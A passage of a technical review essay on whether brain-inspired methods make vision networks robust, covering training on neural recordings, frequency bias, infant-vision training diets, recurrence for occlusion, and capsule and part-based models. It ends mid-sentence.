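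This result counts against premise 4, that cheaper means do not give the same gain, because anyone can calculate pixel similarities, and 100 to 1,000 images were enough for a useful improvement. It counts less against premise 2, because the pixel target resembles V1's similarities and may capture something that V1 does. However, Attias and colleagues did not use attacks with access to the network's gradients, so the equivalence may not hold under PGD. Pixels are also a plausible substitute only for V1, and a poor one for IT, where two views of the same car can produce similar activity even though their pixels are very different.

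### A preference for coarse detail

The mouse result also fits an earlier explanation. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that training on recordings works partly by making networks rely on low spatial frequencies, which are the broad patches of light and dark in an image. Noise and adversarial perturbations tend to disturb the high frequencies, which are the fine detail, so a network that ignores them should be harder to mislead.

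To measure the preference, Li and colleagues made hybrid images that combined the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another. As they moved the cutoff between the two towards finer detail, networks switched from naming the second picture to naming the first. A network that switches earlier relies more on coarse detail. In the table, the switch point is on a scale where 1 is the finest detail the pixels can show, and the attack size is the average size of the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong answer.

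| Network | Switch point | Attack size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.528 | 1.34/255 |
| ResNet-18 trained on mouse V1 | 0.371 | 3.09/255 |
| VGG-19 | 0.426 | 1.93/255 |
| VGG-19 trained on monkey V1 | 0.376 | 2.64/255 |

The mouse-trained network shifted more towards coarse detail than the monkey-trained one and gained more robustness. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the animals' eyesight. Mouse V1 neurons respond most strongly to stripes of about 0.04 cycles per degree, and each picture filled 67.5 degrees of the mouse's view, which gives 2.7 cycles per picture. For the monkeys, the figures were 2.43 cycles per degree and 6.7 degrees, which give about 16 cycles per picture. A network trained on mouse V1 is therefore, to some extent, learning the mouse's low visual acuity.

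If a preference for coarse detail is enough to make a network robust, blurring the images should work too. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18, choosing a width that softened detail but kept about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network was about as robust as several others built with more elaborate methods. Those networks also preferred coarse detail, although they were trained on adversarial or augmented images rather than brain recordings.

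The explanation works less well for larger images and for the network trained on monkey recordings. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse detail than an ordinary network but did worse on common corruptions, perhaps because their accuracy on clean images was so low. Safarani and colleagues had already found that the network trained on monkey recordings did more than filter out fine detail. They reconstructed noisy pictures from its activity under a limit on total contrast, which forces the reconstruction to keep only what the network is most sensitive to. The reconstructions showed clear object edges and little background noise, whereas filtering the noisy pictures to the same mix of frequencies left more noise.

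*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) tested this more directly by measuring which spatial frequencies matter to networks trained on human brain data. Networks guided by higher brain regions relied less on fine detail and more on coarse detail and the "human channel", a narrow middle band that people use to recognise objects. The researchers then tried to give networks the same preferences without brain data, either by filtering the training images or by adding noise that made the other frequencies less useful. None of these networks became more robust to adversarial attacks.

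This conflicts with the success of the blur filter, though the experiments differed in several ways. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so blurring may remove most of what an attacker can use, and Li and colleagues found that frequency explained less on larger images. Their filter also stayed in place during the attack, whereas a preference learned in training leaves fine detail available to the network and the attacker. The 2026 result shows that a frequency preference is not sufficient for the robustness that human brain data provide, but it may still be necessary. Removing the preference from a brain-trained network, while keeping the rest of the training the same, would test that.

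### Scores across many networks

Training on recordings is an intervention, because researchers change one part of a network's training and see what happens to its robustness. A cheaper approach is to take many existing networks, score each for similarity to the brain and check whether the higher-scoring ones are more robust. A typical brain-similarity score comes from fitting a weighted sum of a network's units to each neuron's responses on some images, then predicting its responses to others:

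R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

where r is the recorded response, r̂ the prediction and r̄ the neuron's average response. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

In the largest comparison using AutoAttack, Hoak and colleagues used 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection. Some compare networks with neural recordings, others compare them with people's behaviour, and the rest, called engineering benchmarks, measure accuracy on ordinary and altered images. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy among 144 networks each average score explained at three ℓ∞ limits.

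| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

All the relationships weakened as the attack grew stronger, and none was statistically significant at the largest limit. Even that limit is an eighth of the one commonly used for CIFAR-10.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was similarity to V2's responses to textures, and the best engineering predictors measured a preference for shape. Hoak and colleagues call such benchmarks strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations stops at 0.4, which suggests the correlations are modest. They propose making networks more secure by training them to score higher on these benchmarks.

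That doesn't follow from a correlation. The 144 networks included adversarially trained ones, and the most robust networks had tightly clustered scores. If adversarial training increases both robustness and shape bias, the two will be correlated even if raising shape bias alone doesn't improve security. Such correlations can be misleading. The fMRI benchmarks tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness, yet Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them on fMRI data.

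Whether similarity to the brain is associated with robustness also depends on the brain area and the images used to record from it. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 ImageNet-trained networks using effective robustness, a measure that removes the advantage of high accuracy on clean images. Networks that were more robust to changes of texture were more similar to V1 and V2, whether the people in the scanner had viewed natural or synthetic images. For V4 and IT, similarity was associated with robustness only when the brain data came from synthetic images, so the paper's title is a little broader than its finding.

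Causation could also run the other way, with robustness making networks more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tests this by measuring whether two systems find the same images easy or hard to categorize. It reports that nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks were no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, even though adversarial training had made them much less like ordinary networks.

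### What a high score leaves out

A network's brain-similarity score may be a poor guide to robustness because it is measured on familiar images rather than the altered ones that matter for robustness. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes a study in which Madan and colleagues collected 300,000 pairs of images and neural responses from seven macaques. They fitted network features to IT responses in the usual way, then changed properties such as the contrast, hue and saturation of the images. The fitted models predicted responses to the unfamiliar images only about 20% as well. A network that explains half the variation in responses to familiar images might therefore explain only a tenth for altered ones.

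The animals' task may matter too. Most benchmarks use recordings from passive viewing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* found that networks matched IT less well when two macaques performed an object discrimination task than when they viewed passively.

The usual score also measures only whether a network's units can predict neurons, not whether neurons can predict the units. *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), from York University in Canada, measured both using recordings from macaque IT. Networks that explained about half the variation in neural responses contained many features that the neurons could not predict. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It used 1,320 photographs and synthetic images, plus 300 artworks and simple drawings, according to Al Bayan's *Study Reveals AI Processes Visual Information Differently from the Human Brain* (2026).

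The gap matters for adversarial attacks. If a network has 1,000 units and 100 of them behave like IT neurons, the fitting procedure can give large weights to those 100 and near-zero weights to the rest, so the network gets a high score. But its classifier may use all 1,000, and an attacker can exploit the 900 that have no counterpart in the brain.

### Using a network to control neurons

A harder test is to use a network to control a neuron's firing instead of predicting it. The experimenter fits the network's features to the neuron as usual, then adjusts a photograph until the network predicts a chosen firing rate. Repeating this for a range of rates gives a series of images. If the network models the neuron well, the neuron's firing should rise step by step across the series when the monkey sees the images.

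The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) applies this test to leading models that predict neural responses about equally well. Each series covered 11 firing rates, some far beyond the neuron's normal range. The test revealed differences between the models that their prediction scores had not shown.

Earlier reports of the work describe those differences. Prince (2025) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version predicted IT responses to natural images about equally well. According to *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, the experimenters made images with each network and showed them to the same monkey the next day, and only the robust network's images gave precise control over neural firing. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025)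 extends the result to an adversarially trained vision transformer. For some recording channels, the correlation between intended and actual firing was above 0.8. The robust networks' images also changed in shape, while other networks' images changed mainly in texture.

These results suggest that adversarial training, which uses no brain data, can make a network's features more like those of neurons. They seem to contradict the finding that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to V4 and IT, but that comparison was based on decisions about whole categories, while the control test is done one neuron at a time.

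The design of the control test may also favour robust networks. To make the images, the experimenter follows the network's gradient, much as an attacker does. In an ordinary network, faint patterns that barely affect the neuron can be enough to produce the chosen prediction, so its images fail for the same reason that it is easy to attack. It would be useful to run the test on a network trained on recordings but not on adversarial images. If that network controlled neurons well but was still easy to attack, it would show more clearly than any comparison of scores that a network can be similar to the brain without being robust.

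## Training that follows the development of infant vision

Babies see poorly at first, and some researchers think this helps them learn to recognise objects by overall shape. They imitate this by training networks on pictures that begin blurred, faint and nearly grey and become clearer as training goes on. Networks trained this way rely on shape much more than standard models do and are usually more accurate on corrupted images. Showing the same degraded pictures in random order works less well. The networks' resistance to adversarial attacks is uncertain because the main tests used extremely small perturbations.

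### Why poor eyesight might be useful

A newborn's visual acuity is roughly 20/600, so a baby 20 feet from an object sees only the detail that an adult with normal sight would see from 600 feet. At that acuity, the baby can see the outline of a nearby dog but not the texture of its fur. A visual system that starts learning from such blurry input has to combine information from large parts of the scene, and it may keep doing so after its eyesight improves.

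Children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, provide some evidence. By the time surgeons remove the cataracts, the rest of the eye has matured, so the child's first clear view is sharper and more colourful than a newborn's. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which treated children could tell faces apart by local features but missed changes in how the features were arranged, and another study in which they were much worse at recognising grey pictures than coloured ones. Both findings fit the idea that a blurry, colourless start teaches something that is hard to learn later. But these children also had very little vision in early life, which could have caused the same problems. Experimenters can separate the two explanations in a network, because they can remove the blurry stage without changing anything else.

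The first experiments with networks used only blur, and researchers disagreed about its value. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues described a potential downside of starting with high acuity, and Katzhendler and Weinshall replied the next year with a potential upside. In 2021 Jang and Tong trained networks on blurry and then clear images, and reported core differences between face and object processing. Training with fixed stages of blur made networks more robust, but their shape bias stayed far below people's.

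### From birth to age 25

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, added contrast and colour. (Lu also led the All-TNN study of topographic networks.) They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. During training, each picture passes through three filters set for a given age in months. They call this sequence the developmental visual diet, or DVD. The networks themselves are ordinary, and all the tests use unfiltered images.

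The first filter blurs the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels under a bell curve of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · a)

where w is the width of the picture in pixels and a is the acuity at that age, written as a fraction. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, 1.5 pixels at 20/100 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

The second filter imitates poor contrast sensitivity. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and angles, some strong and some weak. The filter calculates the power of each pattern, deletes those below a threshold and puts the picture back together. The threshold is

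T(t) = P_max · β · (1 − C(t)) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C(t) is contrast sensitivity at age t as a share of its adult peak. The threshold is P_max multiplied by a small fraction, β, and by the share of adult sensitivity that the child still lacks. Once the child is older than λ months, the formula also divides the threshold by t/λ, so it falls faster.

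Suppose P_max is 1,000,000, β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. For a newborn with no contrast sensitivity, the filter deletes every pattern with a power below a threshold of 100. The threshold falls to 20 at 60 months if sensitivity is 80% of the adult level, and to 1 at 200 months if sensitivity is 98% (1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 / 2).

The third filter mixes a grey copy of the picture with the colour original:

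picture(t) = (1 − S(t)) · grey + S(t) · colour

where S(t) is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

Lu and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. In DVD-S, the variant that most favours shape, each epoch stands for one month, so the network reaches age 25 at the end of training. An epoch stands for two months in DVD-B, a compromise, and four months in DVD-P, which favours accuracy. DVD-B therefore reaches age 25 after 150 epochs and DVD-P after 75, and both presumably train on clear pictures from then on.

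The human data determine how each curve rises, but not how severe the contrast filter is. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of β, λ and months per epoch on a small dataset, and picked three that represented different trade-offs between accuracy and shape bias. DVD-S therefore has a high shape bias partly because they chose settings that produced it. They then used the same settings on larger datasets and got similar results.

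### Shape bias and hidden shapes

On ecoset, a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had a shape bias of 0.34, meaning it followed shape in about a third of its decisions when shape and texture conflicted. DVD-S raised this to 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for adults. DVD-P reached 0.70, and its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 63.0% to 65.0%. DVD-B reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The diet also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels. Few interventions change shape bias this much with so little loss of accuracy. For comparison, the network trained in 2018 on images with painted textures lost 16 points.

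A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can find a shape in a cluttered picture. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, introduced IllusionBench to test this ability. Its pictures are scenes arranged to form another object, such as a forest in which the trees and shadows outline a cat. Lu and colleagues used 6,874 of these pictures, with 16 hidden shapes in 11 kinds of scene. Each model assigned every picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the table shows how often that category matched the hidden shape.

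| Model | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on painted textures | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% |

DVD-S did much better than the other models but still missed the shape in almost two thirds of the pictures. Its answers matched the scene only 20% of the time, compared with about 60% for most other models. DVD-P, the variant that loses no accuracy, did no better than an ordinary ViT-L. The network trained on painted textures scored poorly despite its high shape bias, which suggests that it had learned to ignore texture but not to combine distant parts of a picture.

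The comparison with the three multimodal models is less fair. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for an ImageNet category and don't mention a hidden shape. A model that detected both the forest and the cat could reasonably have answered with the forest. These models are also several generations old, dating from 2024 and early 2025.

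Newer work doesn't show how well current models would do. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models, most of them from 2025, and included IllusionBench pictures. Models that can generate images as well as interpret them generally did worse than the models they were built from, but they did consistently better on visual illusions. The models answered questions about each picture instead of assigning it an ImageNet category, so their scores can't be compared with DVD-S's 36.2%. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

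Other tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond IllusionBench. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading multimodal models were much worse than people at matching the same shape across changes in orientation, texture or setting, and had particular trouble with abstract shapes. An article in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), describes a study in which Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. For pictures without texture, this supports premise 1, that human vision withstands changes that break standard models.

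### Corrupted images

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. At high severities, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on damage such as pixelation. These ratios may make the gains sound larger than they are, since going from 5% to 15% would triple a network's accuracy. As the blur on pictures of objects and faces increased, DVD-B's accuracy fell at about the same rate as that of 20 people.

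The blur results are the least surprising, because DVD-B had trained on blurred pictures. Noise, rain and snow are better tests, since none of them appeared in the training images. DVD-B also improved on weather effects, unlike EVNet and the network trained on monkey recordings. However, the weather effects did not include fog, for which a contrast filter might be especially relevant.

The ordinary network was a reasonable baseline, because both networks trained with the same routine augmentation, which included some blurring, greying and changes of brightness. But Lu and colleagues did not compare DVD-B with a network trained using a strong augmentation method such as PRIME, which beat EVNet on corruptions. They therefore did not test premise 4, that simpler methods do not give the same gain. The diet is also simple to apply, because it only filters the training images and needs no brain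 recordings or new architecture.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Under the study's strongest projected-gradient (PGD) attack, DVD-B kept 39% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 11%. The attack could change pixel brightness by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked image in such a file would round the change away. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 31 times larger.

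VOneNet easily beat a plain ResNet-50 at almost the same perturbation limit as DVD-B's, but lost nearly all its accuracy when the limit was 16 times larger. DVD-B might fail in the same way, although it has no internal noise, feedback or rounding steps, which are the most common causes of masked gradients. Its gain against tiny perturbations is probably real, and running AutoAttack at larger limits would show how far it extends.

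Lu and colleagues also trained networks on PGD attacks with limits of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks resisted gradient-based attacks well. DVD-B did better on what the study calls black-box attacks, with about twice the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks under the heaviest impulse noise. But those attacks consist of random noise, so they test robustness to corruptions, which adversarial training often reduces, as Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2021. The comparison therefore shows that the diet prepares networks better for noisy pictures, but not that it defends them better against an attacker. Training on the diet also took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

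### Contrast matters more than blur

To find out which filter was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the seven possible combinations of filters. The table shows the shape bias of some of these networks.

| Filters used in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast alone produced about three quarters of the gain. It was also the most important filter for robustness to corruptions and attacks, while blur and colour helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed pictures. Lu and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, but the difference between blur and contrast is too large to dismiss easily. This difference could explain why earlier experiments with blur had modest results.

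Their explanation is that strong patterns carry the overall structure of a scene, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Blur removes fine detail even when it is strong, such as the sharp edge of an object, and keeps broad patterns even when they are weak. The contrast filter keeps strong patterns, whether fine or broad. This may be why the diet made networks harder to attack, while the simpler frequency filtering tried by Shao, Ren and colleagues did not.

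It is less clear that shape bias causes the robustness. Shape bias and robustness both usually increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, but the filtering also changed and could have caused each increase separately. EVNet without its P cells had a high shape bias but did badly on corrupted images.

### Development, or data augmentation in a particular order?

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the pictures matters or the diet is simply a new kind of data augmentation. They shuffled the settings for blur, contrast and colour across the training period. From the equivalent of 20 months onwards, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled one, averaged over three runs. This control did not measure accuracy on corrupted or attacked images.

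Cai and colleagues tested the effect of order on robustness directly, in work that appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. Their method, CATDiet, has no contrast filter. Pictures go from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp in stages, and the network also learns to represent neighbouring frames of a video alike. They trained networks without labels on videos that circle around objects from ten categories, then measured mean corruption error, for which lower is better. With the colour schedule alone, a ResNet's results were:

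| Training pictures | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| Colour to grey | 94.1% |
| All stages in random order | 87.3% |
| Grey to colour | 84.8% |

Random order reduced the error by 3.5 points, and the natural order reduced it by another 2.5. A little more than half of the benefit therefore came from ordinary data augmentation, and the rest came from the order. Combining colour, blur and video continuity lowered the error to 72.0%.

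These baselines lacked some of the augmentation that engineers normally use. Cai and colleagues ran a harder test with CombDiet, which spends the first 30% of training on CATDiet and the rest on standard augmentation, with the video objective throughout. They used footage from a camera worn by one young child, and compared CombDiet with standard training by two methods that need no labels, SimCLR and DINO. In DINO, one network learns to match the output of another. The table gives the mean corruption error on 15 ImageNet categories, averaged over three runs.

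| Network | CombDiet | Shuffled | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 71.5% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| DINO, transformer | 70.3% | 77.5% | 70.2% |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7% | 89.6% | 77.4% |

CombDiet beat standard training in three of the four cases and tied in the other. The shuffled version was worse than standard training in all four, which is hard to explain if the diet is only augmentation. However, Cai and colleagues describe the second phase of the shuffled version as standard training and don't mention the video objective. If they dropped that objective, its absence explains part of the gap between CombDiet and the shuffled version.

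The effect on shape was less consistent. With SimCLR, the ResNet's shape bias rose from 41.1% to 45.1%, but its accuracy on black silhouettes fell from 54.4% to 41.1%. The DINO transformer's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 51.1% to 62.2%. The silhouettes came from only three categories, so random guessing would score 33%.

The order of the training stages seems to matter more than matching the exact timing of human development. Cai and colleagues based their stage lengths on the rapid improvement of infant vision, with the longest stage first. When they made all the stages equally long, a SimCLR transformer's accuracy on clean images barely changed for colour (62.6% instead of 62.8%) or blur (54.0% instead of 54.4%), and fell by two points for the full CATDiet. Lu and colleagues also got similar results from several versions of the contrast filter, including one that followed human sensitivity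 to each width of stripe separately. An engineer could probably use any gradual schedule from degraded to clear pictures and keep much of the benefit.

Both methods also simulate a baby's immaturity only by altering the image, although part of that immaturity is in the developing brain. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) gave small learning networks input that was filtered for each age. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be decoded from the developing network (R² = 0.00), while a network trained directly on the same filtered input reached 0.57. The filtered input still contained the information, but the young network had not yet learned to extract it.

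## Recognising partly hidden objects, and models built from parts

People can often recognise an object when most of it is hidden. Researchers have tried to give networks this ability by adding recurrent connections, which let a network process an image in several steps, or by representing objects as arrangements of parts. Both approaches beat convolutional networks in early comparisons, but deeper or better-designed standard networks have since closed most of the gap. In a 2024 test on real photographs of partly hidden objects, a standard vision transformer came within three percentage points of people. CompositionalNet, a part-based model designed for occlusion, did worse than every standard model in the test.

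### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Noise usually changes every pixel a little, so averaging neighbouring pixels can recover much of the original image. Occlusion hides part of the object completely and leaves the rest intact. If a bush covers a car's back wheel, averaging cannot recover the wheel. The bush also adds edges and textures that a network may mistake for parts of the car.

Some experiments test only the first of these problems. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, for example, describes hiding parts of pictures with soft-edged blobs, so that the blobs add few edges. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that deleting parts of an object is a poor substitute for natural occlusion. They covered computer-generated digits with fragments of other digits, so a picture of a 4 might also contain pieces of a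 7 and an 8.

People can perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, which psychologists call amodal completion. A visible occluder can make this easier. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) found that people recognised objects behind a black surface more accurately than objects with parts deleted. The surface presumably shows that the missing parts are hidden rather than absent.

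### Evidence for recurrence in people

Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used pictures with parts of the object deleted, which they considered the harder case. They showed 21 people pictures of 325 objects (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles), each for 25 to 150 ms, with only random patches of the object visible. People chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% when about 10% was visible. Guessing among the five categories would be right 20% of the time.

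Accuracy on partial objects fell sharply when a noise pattern immediately followed the picture, whereas with whole objects the pattern affected accuracy only at the shortest viewing times. If such a pattern cuts recurrent processing short, recognising partial objects probably depends more on that processing. *Beyond core object recognition* similarly reports that a noise pattern impaired recognition only when objects were occluded, and that it reduced the information about those objects in magnetic recordings of brain activity between 185 and 237 ms.

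The timing of brain responses also suggests extra processing. In epilepsy patients with electrodes in the visual cortex, responses to partial objects came later than responses to whole ones. Tang and colleagues found that the noise pattern impaired recognition more for pictures that evoked later responses, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and came from only two electrodes. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* describes a study in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 ms before V1 neurons did. This reverses the usual order and suggests feedback from V2 to V1.

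*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes cells in mouse V1 that respond to illusory contours, which are edges that the visual system infers from surrounding shapes. When the experimenters stimulated these cells with light, V1 produced the activity pattern for the contour even though the mouse was shown nothing. This is more direct evidence than a delay for premise 2, that an identifiable feature of the visual system is responsible for its robustness. However, it shows only that circuits in V1 can complete a contour, not that an animal needs them to recognise a hidden object.

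### Recurrent networks and deeper ones

Tang and colleagues trained a classifier on AlexNet's responses to whole objects and tested it on partial ones. It did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. They then connected the 4,096 units in one of AlexNet's last layers to one another, forming a Hopfield network, which can restore a stored pattern from an incomplete one. In simplified form, the update is

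h(t + 1) = clip( W h(t) )

where h is the layer's activity, W contains the new connections, and the clip function limits each value to between −1 and 1. Suppose the network has stored the pattern p = (1, 1, −1, −1), with each connection equal to the product of the two values it links. If a partial picture produces (1, 0, 0, −1), multiplying by W gives (2, 2, −2, −2), and clipping restores p.

Tang and colleagues stored the layer's response to each whole object in this way. Accuracy on partial objects rose to 57%, approaching human accuracy. Feeding in the noise pattern after two steps cut accuracy to 37%, much as the pattern had impaired human recognition. The recurrent network had some advantage in this comparison because its connections contained information about the whole objects. However, further training on those objects did not help AlexNet when little of an object was visible.

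Spoerer and colleagues trained their networks on occluded digits from the start. The table shows the error rate with 50 fragments covering the picture.

| Network | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 9,898 | 75.6% |
| One-way, twice as many filters | 38,218 | 68.5% |
| One-way, larger filters | 26,794 | 29.6% |
| Top-down feedback | 19,114 | 17.0% |
| Lateral recurrence | 28,330 | 11.1% |
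| Lateral recurrence and top-down feedback | 37,546 | 9.3% |

The one-way network with larger filters misclassified 0.34% of uncovered digits, so it had learned the digits and failed because of the fragments. But larger filters reduced the error by 46 points, more than adding recurrence did afterwards. Recurrence also lets each unit draw on a larger area of the image, which could explain part of its benefit. And the recurrent networks ran for four steps, so they did more successive processing than the one-way networks.

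In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of depth by training 23 networks to name two overlapping items of clothing, with 50 to 75% of the back item hidden. Most recurrent networks were more accurate than one-way networks with the same number of layers. However, a one-way network with twelve convolutional layers was more accurate than most of the recurrent ones and nearly matched the best, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended much more on the number of successive processing steps than on the number of weights. An engineer can therefore get most of the benefit of recurrence by adding layers, though this requires more weights.

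Recurrence did lead to a distinctive strategy called explaining away, in which identifying the object in front helps account for the missing parts of the one behind it. Almost all the recurrent networks recognised the back object more accurately when they had to name the front one first. Naming the back object first did not help them recognise the front one, which had no missing parts to explain.

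Kang and colleagues then replaced a network's internal state after the first step with its state for a picture with a different item in front. Accuracy fell for the item at the back but barely changed for the one in front. The order of naming also mattered in CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the ventral stream, when they trained it on realistic 3D scenes. One-way networks also benefited when a middle layer named the front item before a later layer named the one behind. Explaining away therefore seems to depend on the order of processing and does not strictly require recurrence.

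People showed a similar effect. Kang and colleagues briefly showed 41 people a single item, then a picture of two overlapping items, and asked them to name the one at the back. They were right 76.5% of the time when they had first seen the item in front, and 72.5% when they had first seen a random item. They also responded about 40 ms faster after seeing the front item. This fits explaining away, although the preview may also have reduced confusion about which item to name.

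### Models built from parts

A front wheel and a windscreen may be enough to identify a car if they are visible in the right places. A part-based model makes this inference explicit by representing an object as a set of parts in a spatial arrangement.

George and colleagues introduced one such model, the recursive cortical network, in *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). Vicarious, the company behind it, says the design incorporates clues from the cortex. The network is generative, meaning it represents how objects could have produced an image. Its components interpret an image by exchanging messages until they settle on a consistent explanation. This process simultaneously recognises objects, separates them from one another and works out what is hidden.

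*Explaining Visual Cortex Phenomena using Recursive Cortical Network* reports that the recursive cortical network outperformed deep networks at reading text in natural scenes and was 300 times more data-efficient. It also broke text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. These words are a good test of whether a model can separate overlapping shapes, but they are much simpler than photographs. The deep networks in the comparison also date from 2017 or earlier.

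Thousand-brains systems are modelled on the cortical column, a small vertical section of the cortex that *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) treats as the brain's basic computational unit. Each column becomes a learning module that builds its own models of objects from sensing and movement, and the modules share what they infer. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested the first implementation, called Monty. It attributes Monty's robust recognition to its structured object models and its speed to voting among the modules. It also reports that Monty compares favourably with deep learning architectures in computational efficiency. That result doesn't show whether Monty would beat a standard network on photographs of partly hidden objects, and the project's researchers describe their work as at an early stage.

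### Capsule networks and a stronger baseline

Capsule networks add a part-based structure to a convolutional network. The activities of the units in each capsule form a vector, whose length represents the probability that a part or object is present and whose direction represents its properties. Each part capsule uᵢ predicts, or votes for, the vector of every possible object j:

sⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ (uᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

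vⱼ = ( ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) ) · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix and cᵢⱼ is the weight on the vote. The second equation scales the length to between 0 and 1, so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Dynamic routing then increases the weight on votes that agree with vⱼ and repeats the calculation. If two eyes and a mouth all predict the same upright face, their votes reinforce one another, while a part belonging to an object in front of the face should lose influence.

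Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced a version of the capsule network in 2017. They trained it on ordinary MNIST digits and tested it on rotated, stretched and shifted ones. It reached 79% accuracy, compared with 66% for a convolutional network. It also did well at recognising two overlapping digits.

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, objected that the convolutional baseline was weak because it lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each feature map over the whole image and so makes position matter less. A simple convolutional network with this step scored 94.1% on the altered digits, with fewer than half as many weights as the capsule network. Gu and colleagues stopped training all the main networks at about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, so accuracy on those digits doesn't explain the difference.

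They also tested the capsule network's components separately. In a simplified version, dynamic routing lowered accuracy on the altered digits from 93.6% to 90.1%. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites later work in which every routing method proposed by then did worse than weighting the votes equally or at random.

Results are more mixed for overlapping digits, which are closer to occlusion. Routing did help the capsule network, which did much better than the convolutional network with global average pooling. But another convolutional network, with large filters and no such pooling, scored 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network won every test. Their results still remove the main evidence that capsules make a network more robust.

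### How CompositionalNets discount an occluder

CompositionalNets explicitly model occluders, the things that hide part of an object. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) started with a standard convolutional network, which turns an image into a grid of features. They replaced its final classifier with a model that learns a dictionary of part-like patterns, such as the top of a bicycle wheel, and maps of where each pattern usually appears on each kind of object. Each kind of object has four maps, which come to represent different viewpoints. Five occluder models, learned from pictures without any of the target objects, represent the features of ordinary clutter.

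The score for each category is

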